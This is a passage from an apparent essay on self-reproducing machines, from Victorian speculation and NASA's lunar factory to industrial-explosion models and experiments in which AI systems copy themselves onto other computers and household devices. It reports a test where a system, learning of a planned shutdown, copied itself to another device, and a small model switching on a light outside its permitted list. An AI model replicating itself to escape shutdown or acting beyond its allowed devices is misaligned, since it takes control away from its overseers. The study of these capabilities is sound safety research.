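The same reasoning applies to the physical experiments. If someone altered the program in all four cubes of a Cornell robot before it reproduced, the offspring would get one altered cube from its parent and three new ones with the original program. Jacobson's A cars also came with their own instructions, and the frog cells with their own genomes. The trilobite and the seal each produced a robot of the same shape, but the operator decided how many modules to collect. Penrose's blocks were the simplest parts in any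 of these experiments, yet only their offspring clearly inherited a difference from the parent. The frog clusters may be a partial exception, since smaller parents tended to make smaller offspring, but that difference soon ended the line.

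## What the machines would still need, and how fast they could multiply

A robot that stacks finished cubes into a copy of itself does only the last step of making a robot. Before that, people have mined the ore, refined the metal, wound the motors, made the chips and written the program. Engineers call the share of its own needs that a system supplies its *closure*. There are several kinds:

- *Matter closure*: the system obtains and refines all its own materials.
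- *Parts closure*: it makes every component it contains.
- *Energy closure*: it generates all the power it needs.
- *Information closure*: it holds all the plans and makes all the decisions.
- *Labour closure*: it does all the work, including assembly and repair.

Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, name matter, energy and information as the basic requirements for self-reproducing machines. They treat parts as a problem of matter, and human remote control as a gap in information. This section lists labour separately because the Victorian argument was mostly about the work people did for machines.

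A fully closed system can still use ore and sunlight from outside, as long as it digs the ore and collects the sunlight itself. A closure percentage also means little without a statement of what it measures. A 100-ton factory that imports one ton of chips and makes the rest of its parts has 99% closure by mass, but it can't produce anything without those chips.

### Whether machines would go on needing people

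In his 1863 letter, Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, mend them when they were sick, help with the birth of their young and turn their dead into new machines.

This dependence would give machines a reason to keep some people alive and working, but not necessarily to treat them kindly. Mine owners depended on pit ponies and kept many of them underground for years. Machines would also have this reason to keep only as many people as they need, and that number falls as labour closure rises. But a few people could keep a great deal of power if they alone could do one essential job, just as a shortage of one ton of chips can stop a 100-ton factory.

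George Eliot has a character named Trost argue that machines depend on people in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). The narrator is uneasy about new devices such as a machine that weighs gold sovereigns and rejects the light ones. Trost replies that machines need human skill to build them and feed them with material, so "When we cease, they cease." The narrator answers that if machines need less attention as they improve, as Trost believes, they might eventually acquire "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction".

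Machines with those three powers would no longer need any of the services on Butler's list, so his reason for expecting them to treat people kindly would no longer hold. Eliot's narrator imagines machines with no consciousness, and so no motive to harm people, but thinks people would still dwindle because the machines would do everything better.

The narrator's reasoning has a gap, because the machines' need for people may keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. An engine that needs one stoker instead of ten still stops without him. Trost was right that the machines of 1879 depended on people, though that dependence might not be permanent, as the narrator argued. To get further, someone had to design a self-reproducing factory and work out where each of its supplies would come from.

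### NASA's lunar factory

A NASA team attempted this in the summer of 1980 at the University of Santa Clara in California. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), NASA's record of the work, describes a reprogrammable factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself, which could then build more.

In the team's main design, a rocket would land a 100-ton "seed". Five robots would melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to pave a platform, while others dug more soil from a surrounding pit. One section of the factory would extract metals and other elements with acid, another would cast and laser-cut parts, and a third would assemble them. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. After a year of unpacking, the seed would be a disc 120 metres across and could make 100 tons of its own components each working year.

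The team chose both main figures before doing the detailed calculations. The mass, 100 tons, was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. The replication time, which is how long a factory takes to build a copy of itself, was set at one year as a trial value. The masses of the subsystems then added up to between 63 and 146 tons, with most of the uncertainty in the chemical plant. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle.

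The team estimated that the computer memory needed was 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory stick. But storing the plans is much easier than writing software that can run a mine and a factory unattended. The team allowed for people on Earth to steer the machines instead, which would leave information closure incomplete.

The team sought complete closure but accepted that a few per cent of the factory's mass might have to come from Earth. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that factories could reach 90–96% closure. The remaining 4–10% became known as "vitamin parts", because a factory would need them in small amounts and could not make them. Those factories did not have to reproduce. A self-reproducing factory might well need to import more, because it must also make all its own production machinery.

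### Whether the list of parts ever ends

Every machine added to fill a gap has parts of its own, and those may need yet more machines. Freitas and Gilbreath give a condition for this process to end. Suppose that providing for each part adds *r* new parts to the design on average, and that the new parts need further parts at the same rate. A design that starts with *n* parts then grows to

*n* + *nr* + *nr*² + … = *n* / (1 − *r*)

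With 10,000 parts and *r* = 0.5, the final design has 20,000 parts. With *r* = 0.95, it has 200,000. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends.

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, in the 1980 NASA study *Self-replicating systems*, argued that the list of machines needed to make other machines must end. Taking apart every machine in existence would yield a finite number of parts. A finite number of operations made those parts, so a finite set of machines can make them all. This is correct, but the set might be as large as the world's industry. Freitas and Gilbreath agree that industry as a whole, with its human workers, already makes all its own machines, but they say the smallest self-sufficient machine economy is unknown.

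The NASA team proposed to find out in four stages:

1. A robot builds a copy of itself from supplied parts and gives it a copy of its program. The copy must then do the same, which the team called the fertility test.
2. The robot also builds useful products.
3. The robot gets only bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make every part from them.
4. The system gets only soil and ore.

The laboratory robots made of cubes or folding modules belong to the first stage, since people supplied their parts. The third stage is much harder, because the machines that make the parts are themselves made of parts.

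### Printers and smaller seeds

The best-known attempt to build a machine that makes its own parts from raw stock is RepRap, a 3D printer project that the engineer Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005. The printer melts plastic and lays it down in thin layers. In May 2008 a RepRap made from parts that another RepRap had printed began printing a part for a third.

RepRap can print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. It cannot make its motors, circuit boards, heated nozzle, steel rods or bearings, or supply its own plastic and electricity, and a person has to assemble the printed parts. Its plans are on the internet, where the project's members revise them. Bowyer compared the printers to flowers and people to insects, because people assemble the printers in return for the goods that the printers make. But people also hold the printers'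 plans, so the comparison has the same weakness as Butler's with clover and bumblebees.

The physicist Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed in 2013 that lunar industry start with partial closure. The first machines would be crude, controlled by people on Earth and dependent on imports. Each generation would make more of the next one's parts. They calculated that landing as little as 12 tons of equipment over about 20 years could achieve full closure, with 156 tons of machinery on the Moon by then. This avoids landing a finished self-reproducing factory, but somebody would have to redesign the equipment for each generation.

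### Chips, bearings and motors

Freitas and Gilbreath's examples of vitamin parts include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. All are light compared with the machines that use them, so they are cheap to ship, but making them takes a lot of special equipment.

Whether bearings are an obstacle to closure depends on scale. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world makes tens of billions a year, so they are no obstacle for industry as a whole. A lunar seed would need only a modest number, but it would have to carry equipment to harden steel and grind it into accurate balls and rings.

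A motor is mostly ordinary metalwork, apart from its magnets. The strong magnets in high-temperature motors contain dysprosium, a rare metal that comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Ferrite magnets need no rare metals but are only about a tenth as strong by the usual measure. A factory can therefore make its own motors if it accepts that they, and everything that carries them, will be bulkier.

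Chips are the hardest case. Their features are nanometres across, and making them requires clean rooms and extremely pure chemicals. A single machine that prints the most advanced chips weighs more than the 100-ton lunar seed. A small factory could make older and simpler chips, but even those require a long chain of suppliers.

### The arithmetic of copying

If each factory makes one copy at a time, every copy starts work immediately, and none wears out, the number of factories doubles once per replication time. After a few years, small differences in that time produce very large differences in the number of factories.

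Etzler's tenfold yearly increase means doubling about every 110 days (365 × log₁₀2). *Afterword* recounts his promise that his workless society could exist within ten years. At that rate, one machine would become ten billion in ten years, several for every person then alive. Etzler did not calculate the rate from how long one machine would take to build another.

The number of factories in the NASA team's plan would double once per working year, reaching 512 in the tenth. In its table, the team allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because the Moon's two-week nights would stop a solar-powered factory half the time. The number of factories would therefore double every two calendar years.

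The team also calculated a faster kind of growth, in which all the existing factories work together on the next one. One factory takes a year to build a second, two take half a year to build a third, and *N* take 1/*N* of a year. The total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* years, so for large *N* the number of factories grows by a factor of about 2.72 each working year instead of 2. By the tenth year there would be 12,367 factories, but they would all have to work together to build a new 100-ton factory every 43 minutes of working time. A similar benefit would be more plausible if factories grew gradually, with each new section starting work as soon as it was built.

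Space eventually limits both kinds of growth. About three billion seeds would cover the Moon, and starting from one seed, that would take about 32 doublings. Crowding could slow growth earlier, because a factory with neighbours on every side has no room for offspring. If only the factories at the edge can reproduce, the total number of factories grows with the square of the time.

The need for imports can end exponential growth much sooner. Suppose a 100-ton factory makes 95% of its own mass, so each copy needs 5 tons from Earth. If rockets deliver 500 tons a year, the factories can make at most 100 copies a year, however many factories there are. The table starts with one factory and a replication time of one year.

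| Years | No imports needed | 5% imported | 1% imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 428 | 1,012 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,428 | 6,012 |

For the first seven years, the limit on imports doesn't affect growth. After that, growth in the third column is a steady 100 factories a year. Raising closure from 95% to 99% makes the steady rate five times higher, but growth still stops being exponential. Exponential growth can continue only if the supply of imports grows as fast as the number of factories, or if the factories start making the remaining parts themselves.

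### The argument for an industrial explosion

Workers are the input that factories on Earth cannot make. Several writers have recently argued that AI and robots could replace human workers, and that industry would then multiply like the lunar factories.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, expected AI to start by directing human workers, raising physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace those workers, and the robot factories could replicate about once a year with existing physical technology.

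In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar figure from American economic statistics. He assumes that AI can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and that no other technology improves. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building more factories is of little use without workers to staff them. If factories could also make robot workers, much more of their output could go into building more factories and robots.

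The calculation uses input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Its basic equation, from *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, the opening essay in Binder's longer series, is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry. *Ax* is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car, and *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment. *B* gives the buildings and machines needed for each unit of yearly output, so *gBx* is the new equipment needed to grow at rate *g*. The answer is the largest *g* that all the industries can sustain together. Von Neumann showed how to calculate such a rate for an economy that reinvests everything.

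The table shows how the answer changes as the essay adds costs. It assumes that plants run around the clock, apart from ordinary downtime. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Twice as much equipment for mining and drilling | 0.70 | 1.0 |
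| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots hardly affects the result because they would pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that replaced human labour at $30 an hour around the clock would earn back its price in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as the essay assumes, the doubling time in the second row would rise only to a year and a half.

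In this calculation, machinery makes up 17% of the economy's output, compared with 1% today, and construction makes up 20%, compared with 5%. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* therefore estimates how long the change would take. If people's consumption does not fall, energy output would take roughly four years to double after full automation, and about half as long to double again. Energy output is slow to grow because power stations need a lot of equipment and already form a large part of the economy.

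*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* estimates that industry could grow faster, doubling every four to eight months, if it dropped offices and other things that exist only for human workers and revived some older production methods. The American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because manufacturers have replaced workers with expensive machinery. That saved money when labour was costly, but reproducing a factory now takes more equipment.

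An engineer who commented on the third essay estimated that a self-copying machine shop one-fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, because most processes run faster at smaller scale. He noted that electric motors and ovens are exceptions, and a machine shop that makes its own motors and castings would need both.

### Energy, mines and construction

The most serious physical objection concerns energy. Oil could supply only enough energy to build about twice the present stock of buildings and machines. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. The first essay estimates a growth rate of 0.45 for an economy powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 for one powered by nuclear energy. Neither estimate allows for delays or consumption.

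These rates are well below the 0.70 in the table, which uses extra mining and drilling equipment to represent the cost of giving up fossil fuels. Even these rates may be too high for solar power. A reader replying to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough, and Binder agreed. His later article says that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Doubling in a year therefore seems to require either fossil fuels or better energy technology.

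Metals are a weaker constraint. As the best deposits run out, copper mines might need 3.3 times as much equipment per ton in an economy ten times the present size. But iron is abundant, aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and mining is a small part of the economy. The essay estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

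Construction time matters more as growth speeds up. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and equipment does nothing while it waits for the building. In a simple model from the third essay, capital would grow at rate *a* if it started work immediately, and a delay of τ years reduces the rate to the *g* that satisfies

*g* = *a*·e^(−*g*τ)

With *a* = 0.8 and a delay of one year, *g* is 0.49. If the factories were ten times as productive, so that *a* = 8, *g* would only a little more than triple, to 1.61, because the delay would then limit growth more than productivity does.

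Chips may be the hardest bottleneck to judge. A reader argued that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle, since the industry is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that making chips takes only a small share of the economy's equipment, so investors could make up for long delays by building more plants. He admitted that the statistics might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. The reader's argument is stronger, because a part can be a small share of the total and still be hard to supply, as with the vitamin parts of a lunar factory, which are difficult to make on the moon.

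### Returns, people and permission

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that forecasts of this kind depend on a "knife edge" in the mathematics. In the simplest model, output is proportional to capital raised to the power α. If α is exactly 1, doubling the machines doubles output and growth is exponential, but if α is even slightly lower, returns diminish and growth eventually slows.

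This is a good objection to forecasts of endless growth, but it matters less for the first few doublings. If α is 0.9, the growth rate falls by about a fifth by the time capital has grown tenfold, and by half after it has grown a thousandfold. Such an economy could still become many times larger than today's. A second steel mill can usually work as well as the first, so returns diminish mainly because some inputs, such as good ore, land and human labour, do not multiply along with the mills.

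Human labour could remain necessary for a few tasks. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. The same arithmetic applies to a lunar factory with 5% imports. Growth is exponential at first and later depends on the supply of people. Binder expects that someone will have automated the remaining tasks by then, but he gives no evidence about which tasks would remain or how hard they are. He also assumes that a freed bricklayer or accountant can learn the work that is left.

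Another of the essay's readers asked who would buy the output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Most of the output would be equipment for making more equipment, so consumers would not have to buy it. Others suggested that governments might pay for arms races or enormous projects. But the growth would continue only as long as somebody wanted it to, which depends on politics and cannot be determined from production statistics.

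Governments and local communities could also refuse permission. Binder thinks they could delay an industrial explosion but would find it very hard to prevent one, because production would move to wherever the rules allowed it and the countries that accepted it would become much richer. He argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but closure makes this doubtful. A small country that welcomed the robots would still have to import advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which come from a few companies in a few countries. Those countries could restrict exports, at least until someone else learned to make them.

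Companies building data centres already have trouble getting permission and labour. Latitude Media's *As ChatGPT turns three, something is amiss at the AI-energy nexus* describes growing local opposition, which companies have to overcome at planning boards and permitting authorities. Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, told Fortune (2026) that the data centre boom was turning into an energy crisis, and that the energy crisis was a shortage of labour. Robots might end the shortage, but people have to build the first robot factories and power stations before robots can help.

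### Robots building robots in 2026

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The parts in shortest supply are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current production would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought any. Denain and Rivière think makers could expand this output considerably, because making reducers requires far less accuracy than making chips. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They mostly leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after many capable robots are at work.

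Several companies opened factories in 2026 that the press described as places where robots build robots. The Chinese company UBTECH began production in Liuzhou on 12 September. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives the plant's capacity as 10,000 humanoids a year. Koetsier's *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (2026) reports on an Agile Robots plant, and Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026) covers automated production of XPENG's IRON humanoid.

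The robots' share of the work is less clear than the headlines suggest. According to *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026), robots at Liuzhou "assist" with manufacturing, testing and storage. The ten-minute figure is the interval between one finished robot and the next, not the plant's replication time. At that pace, the line would make 10,000 robots in only a fifth of the year. The replication time would be the time the plant and its robots took to produce another such plant, including the production line, the warehouse and the machines that make the reducers and chips.

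People still do much of the work of building and running factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. With ordinary human crews, it would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

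## Programs and AI systems that copy themselves

A robot factory would probably need months or years to build another factory, but a program can copy itself in seconds because an ordinary computer already does the work of both the constructor and the copier in von Neumann's design. The processor runs whatever program is in memory, and the operating system copies files regardless of their contents. To reproduce, a program only needs to get its code copied to a place where it will run.

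A self-printing program stops short of this, because somebody still has to run what it prints. A computer *worm* copies itself from one computer to another and starts the copy without human help.

A worm depends on its surroundings almost as much as a page depends on a photocopier, but a running worm finds the next computer and gives the commands for copying, while the page does nothing. The worm also seems to meet Doubrovinski's conditions for self-reproduction, because a change to its code appears in its copies, a fault in one running copy usually isn't passed on, and the code stops spreading if no computer runs it. A popular phone app may have far more copies than any worm, but it doesn't reproduce itself, because people choose to install each copy.

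### Copying, starting and sustaining

Reports of software that "self-replicates" can mean any of three things:

- *Copying a file* puts the program's code on another computer, where it may never run.
- *Starting a working copy* means that the code runs on the other computer and can do what the original does.
- *Sustaining a population* means that the copies keep obtaining computing power for new copies, at least as fast as they lose old ones.

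A language model consists mainly of its *weights*, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. A compressed model with eight billion parameters takes up about four gigabytes, which a fast connection can transfer in half a minute. Starting the model is harder because the new computer needs enough memory and the right software. The model also needs a *scaffold*, a program that lets it issue commands to a computer and see the results. Without one, the copied model could answer questions but could not make another copy.

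Sustaining a population is even harder, so a single successful copy is little evidence that a population would last. For example, a population that doubles every three days when nobody removes any copies will shrink if the average copy survives for less than about 4.3 days (3 divided by the natural logarithm of 2).

### Tests of the parts and of the whole

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to spread on its own. These skills include obtaining money, computing power and model weights, setting up a copy, and keeping it running. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that in the summer of 2025 the best models had success rates above 60% but struggled with the later stages of replication, such as keeping copies running on new computers.

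Success on separate tasks can make the whole process look easier than it is. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could carry out the whole process of copying themselves. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two systems, built on models from Meta and Alibaba, had done so without human help. Their 2025 paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported that 11 of the 32 systems they tested had succeeded.

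The 2025 paper uses a fairly strict definition. The system must create a running copy of itself, with the same functions, on a device it can access, and the copy must keep working if the original stops. The team used models that anyone can download, because a system that relies on a model on a company's server cannot make a separate copy of that model. Such a system and its copy would both stop if the company switched the server off.

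The researchers told each system to replicate, but not how, and gave it ten attempts. The target was a simulated computer in their laboratory. An attempt succeeded if the model and its scaffold were both running on the target and responding to messages. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates precisely. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. A system that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts about one time in three, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may have been able to.

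OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models, though generally more capable, could complete only a few of the important subtasks. Pan and colleagues complain that the companies did not describe their scaffolds in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Pan and colleagues' scaffold made the model plan three steps ahead, which may have helped. The tasks also differed, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

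The Fudan tests are good evidence that, by early 2025, some AI systems could copy themselves and get the copies running. They are not evidence that the copies could sustain a population, since the researchers supplied the computers. The researchers also did not require a copy to pass what NASA's team had called the fertility test, which was to make another copy. But software copies can be exact, so a copy of a successful system should be able to do whatever the original did, given another suitable computer.

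### Anthropic's household devices

The AI company Anthropic studied whether models could spread without large data centres. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, concluded that small models might be months away from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. The table combines the results of their three main experiments with details from a Chinese news article, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026).

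| Experiment | Who or what did the setting up | Model set up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | Llama 3.1 8B | It ran on 8 of 9 types of hardware |
| Real TV boxes | The researchers | Gemma 4 26B | It ran across 15 boxes at 0.39 tokens per second |
| Simulated network of 8 devices | GLM-5.2, a larger model | A model with 8 billion parameters | It ran on all 8 devices in four trials and on 7 in the fifth |

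The network experiment comes closest to reproduction. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only downloadable model in the test that completed the whole process. Zhou and Freeman say that stronger models can also complete it. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

The researchers had made the task easier by removing some security steps, as KSL's Reuters story *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* explains. The simulated devices did not require a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. With only five trials, even the success rate in the simplified network is uncertain.

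Small models also got better at the set-up task when they could leave notes for later copies. Their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. A population could therefore get better at copying itself without any change to the model's weights.

Zhou and Freeman predict that a small model will match GLM-5.2 in the simplified network by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate, though they call this a rough estimate. On real devices, a small model would also have to get past working security and run on very little memory.

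A home experiment shows how tight that limit is. In October 2026 a technology writer installed a model with one billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls some of his house lights (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). The model wrote about 13 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, faster than he reads. It passed six of eight simple checks, but it issued a command to switch on a garage light not on its list of permitted devices. A version four times as large might have done better, but it needed more memory than the computer had free. Running a model on a cheap device is now easy, but a model small enough to fit may not be good enough to copy itself reliably.

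### Whether the model reproduced itself

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, rejected Anthropic's conclusion. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the researchers had told the programs to spread, and that the devices needed no login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register*, a technology news site. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw the work as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

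Kurtzer's complaint about the launch is weak if it concerns only the first program, because somebody has to start the first of any kind of machine. His point about the missing logins is stronger, though the researchers had already made it. It limits what the experiment shows about real networks, but not what it shows about the steps after a program has access.

GLM-5.2 was too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. The worm's program spread from device to device, but GLM-5.2 stayed on the server, and the worm installed a different model. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread. GLM-5.2 did not replicate by the Fudan paper's definition. Neither did the small model in the hardware experiment, which set up a different small model.

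Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their forecast depends on combining abilities that they tested separately, and the mistakes of small models show that this can be difficult.

Other researchers have already put some of them together on more powerful computers. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype worm from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow that runs its AI model on the computers it has spread to, so it does not need a server of its own. This makes Zhou and Freeman's forecast more plausible, but their devices have much less computing power.

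### Instructions and spontaneous attempts

In the main Fudan trials and in Anthropic's network, researchers told the systems to copy themselves. The results therefore concern the systems' ability to do so and do not show whether they would try unprompted. AISI likewise says that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model would try to replicate spontaneously.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a system would copy itself without being told to. In one scenario, a system working on an unrelated task found out that people intended to shut it down, and in some cases it copied itself to another device. This is evidence that an instruction to replicate is not always necessary. But the researchers had built the scenario to give the system a reason to copy itself, so it does not show how often a system would do so in ordinary use. In another scenario, the system avoided a shutdown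 because the researchers had instructed it to, so that result is not evidence of spontaneous behavior.

A model's tendency to copy itself without being told to is crucial to the risk that a company will lose control of a model it is using normally. It matters much less to the risk that a criminal will release a worm, because the criminal can instruct the model to copy itself.

### Ordinary worms

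Programs have spread across networks for decades without any AI. In January 2003, the Slammer worm doubled its numbers about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Its code was less than 400 bytes long. *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems", with some reason.

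Slammer could spread only to computers that had one particular flaw in one company's database software. An AI worm might work out how to run on a device its author had never seen. The hardware experiment is evidence for part of this difference, since a small model coped with eight kinds of hardware.

But an AI worm would spread far more slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, and the slowness of the TV boxes helps explain why. If a model needed 50,000 tokens to set up one copy, 15 boxes together producing 0.39 tokens a second would take about 36 hours. Defenders would have much more time than they had with Slammer, but many owners of cheap household devices wouldn't use it, because they never install security updates or notice that anything is wrong.

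If every copy ran on the devices themselves, there would also be no central server to switch off. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to spread through and to prepare for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay".

### Chips, power and maintenance

A self-copying program has almost complete information closure, because it carries its own plan and can make its own decisions. It has no closure of matter, parts or energy, since each copy runs on a computer that people built and supply with power.

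This limits how far the copies can multiply. As 华尔街见闻 recounts, Zhou and Freeman considered a real network of about two million hijacked devices, many of them cheap TV boxes. In groups of 15, these could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. Reaching that number from one copy would take 17 doublings, or about seven weeks if each doubling took three days. Growth would then stop unless the copies found other devices. All the copies together would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a chip that data centres use by the thousand.

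After that, the number of copies could grow only as fast as people made and plugged in new devices, or as fast as the copies learned to use less hardware. Copies that earned money could rent computers instead, but people would still have to make the chips, run the power stations and replace failed parts. A copy can move from one TV box to another before the first breaks, but it cannot repair a box's power supply or build a new box.

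## Inherited variation and growing complexity

When a program copies itself exactly, the thousandth copy can do no more than the first. A line of machines can gain abilities only if some offspring differ from their parents and pass the differences on. In 1891 the American writer Alexander Wilford Hall (1819–1902) argued against expecting much from such variation, saying that no inventor expects a machine to evolve inventions "more complex than itself". Hall had already written about evolution in *The problem of human life* (1877), which reviews Darwin and five other scientists.

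Hall was surely right about what inventors expected in 1891. But no machine reproduced then, so inventors had no experience of what would happen over many generations of machines. To rule out growing complexity over those generations, Hall's principle needs a supporting argument. The obvious one is that a product can contain only what its maker put there.

### Boats, buyers and breeders

In 1860, Asa Gray compared evolution with the history of boats. Owners choose which boats to keep and improve, but wear and shipwreck also remove old ones. The forms between the best sorts disappear, and Gray compared this loss to extinction.

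A sloop is more complex than the first boat, whose maker had no sloop in mind. Designs can therefore become more complex over many generations without anyone planning the final result. But this does not refute Hall, because a person thought of every new rudder and rig.

In Butler's *Erewhon*, a fictional author sees no limit to the improvements that could accumulate if machines "descend with modification from generation to generation", a phrase that echoes Darwin. As *Babbage Meets Darwin* explains, the market drives this process. Buyers choose among machines, but nobody has to want the overall result. A thousand customers may each choose the cheaper of two pumps, and ten years later only that kind is on sale. Butler's author complains that machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference" for material over spiritual interests. He also fears that machines will make strong and weak people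 so equal that the human body will degenerate.

Butler had used the same idea differently in his 1865 article, which treats machines as limbs. In that article, natural selection acts on people and their tools together. People with useful tools survive, and the tools descend with modifications as part of human society. In *Erewhon*, by contrast, people select among the machines.

Useful differences can accumulate whoever or whatever does the selecting, which weakens the obvious objection that Gray and Butler describe breeding, not natural selection. Darwin himself used pigeon breeding to introduce natural selection. But the selector affects which differences accumulate. Breeders have produced sheep that need shearing, and buyers may produce machines that sell well but could not keep themselves running.

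The objection could go further, because Gray's boats and Butler's machines depend on people even more than farm animals do. A pigeon breeder has to wait for a bird with an unusual tail to hatch, but an engineer can think of a new part and add it.

| Case | Source of the differences | What decides which differences last | What makes the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray's boats | Owners' ideas | Owners' choices, wear and wrecks | Boatbuilders |
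| Butler's machines | Engineers' ideas | Buyers' choices | Machines and workers |
| Farm animals | Accidents of heredity | Breeders' choices | The animals |
| Marshall's machines | Accidents | Success in getting fuel | The machines |

### Marshall's learning machine

Alfred Marshall removed people from all three roles in "Ye Machine", a paper he wrote in about 1867 that was not published until 1994. He wanted to know how much of the mind's activity a mechanism could account for, so he began with learning and came to reproduction later.

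The machine can sense its surroundings and act on them. It contains many wheels of different sizes. When two wheels happen to turn at the same time, the machine connects them with a loose band. After that, when one wheel turns, the other tends to turn too, unless something resists it and the band slips. Every time the two wheels turn together again, the band tightens.

Suppose one wheel turns when a bell rings and another turns when the machine opens its fuel door. If someone always rings the bell while delivering coal, the band between the wheels tightens. Eventually the bell alone opens the door. The machine has learned to connect the two events, although nobody designed it to respond to bells.

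Marshall also described how the machine could learn from the good or bad results of its actions. A second layer of mechanism, which he called the Cerebrum, would let it work through a series of future events before acting.

He then argued that such machines could evolve:

1. The machine, like Paley's watch, might make others like itself.
2. These descendants may differ slightly from their parent by accident.
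3. Those best suited to their surroundings get fuel most easily and are likely to stay active longest.
4. Natural selection is then in full operation, although it involves "only purely mechanical agencies".

The third step is incomplete, because a machine that ran for a century without making another would contribute nothing to later generations. The argument works if machines that find more fuel also produce more offspring, which is plausible, but Marshall did not say this.

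He also did not explain how the machine would make another, or how an accidental difference would pass to the next generation. If every machine built its offspring from the same fixed pattern, a useful difference in one machine would disappear when that machine stopped. Selection could turn a useful response into an instinct even if machines did not inherit learned connections, provided that a machine left its parent's workshop with one band already tight and passed this trait to its own offspring.

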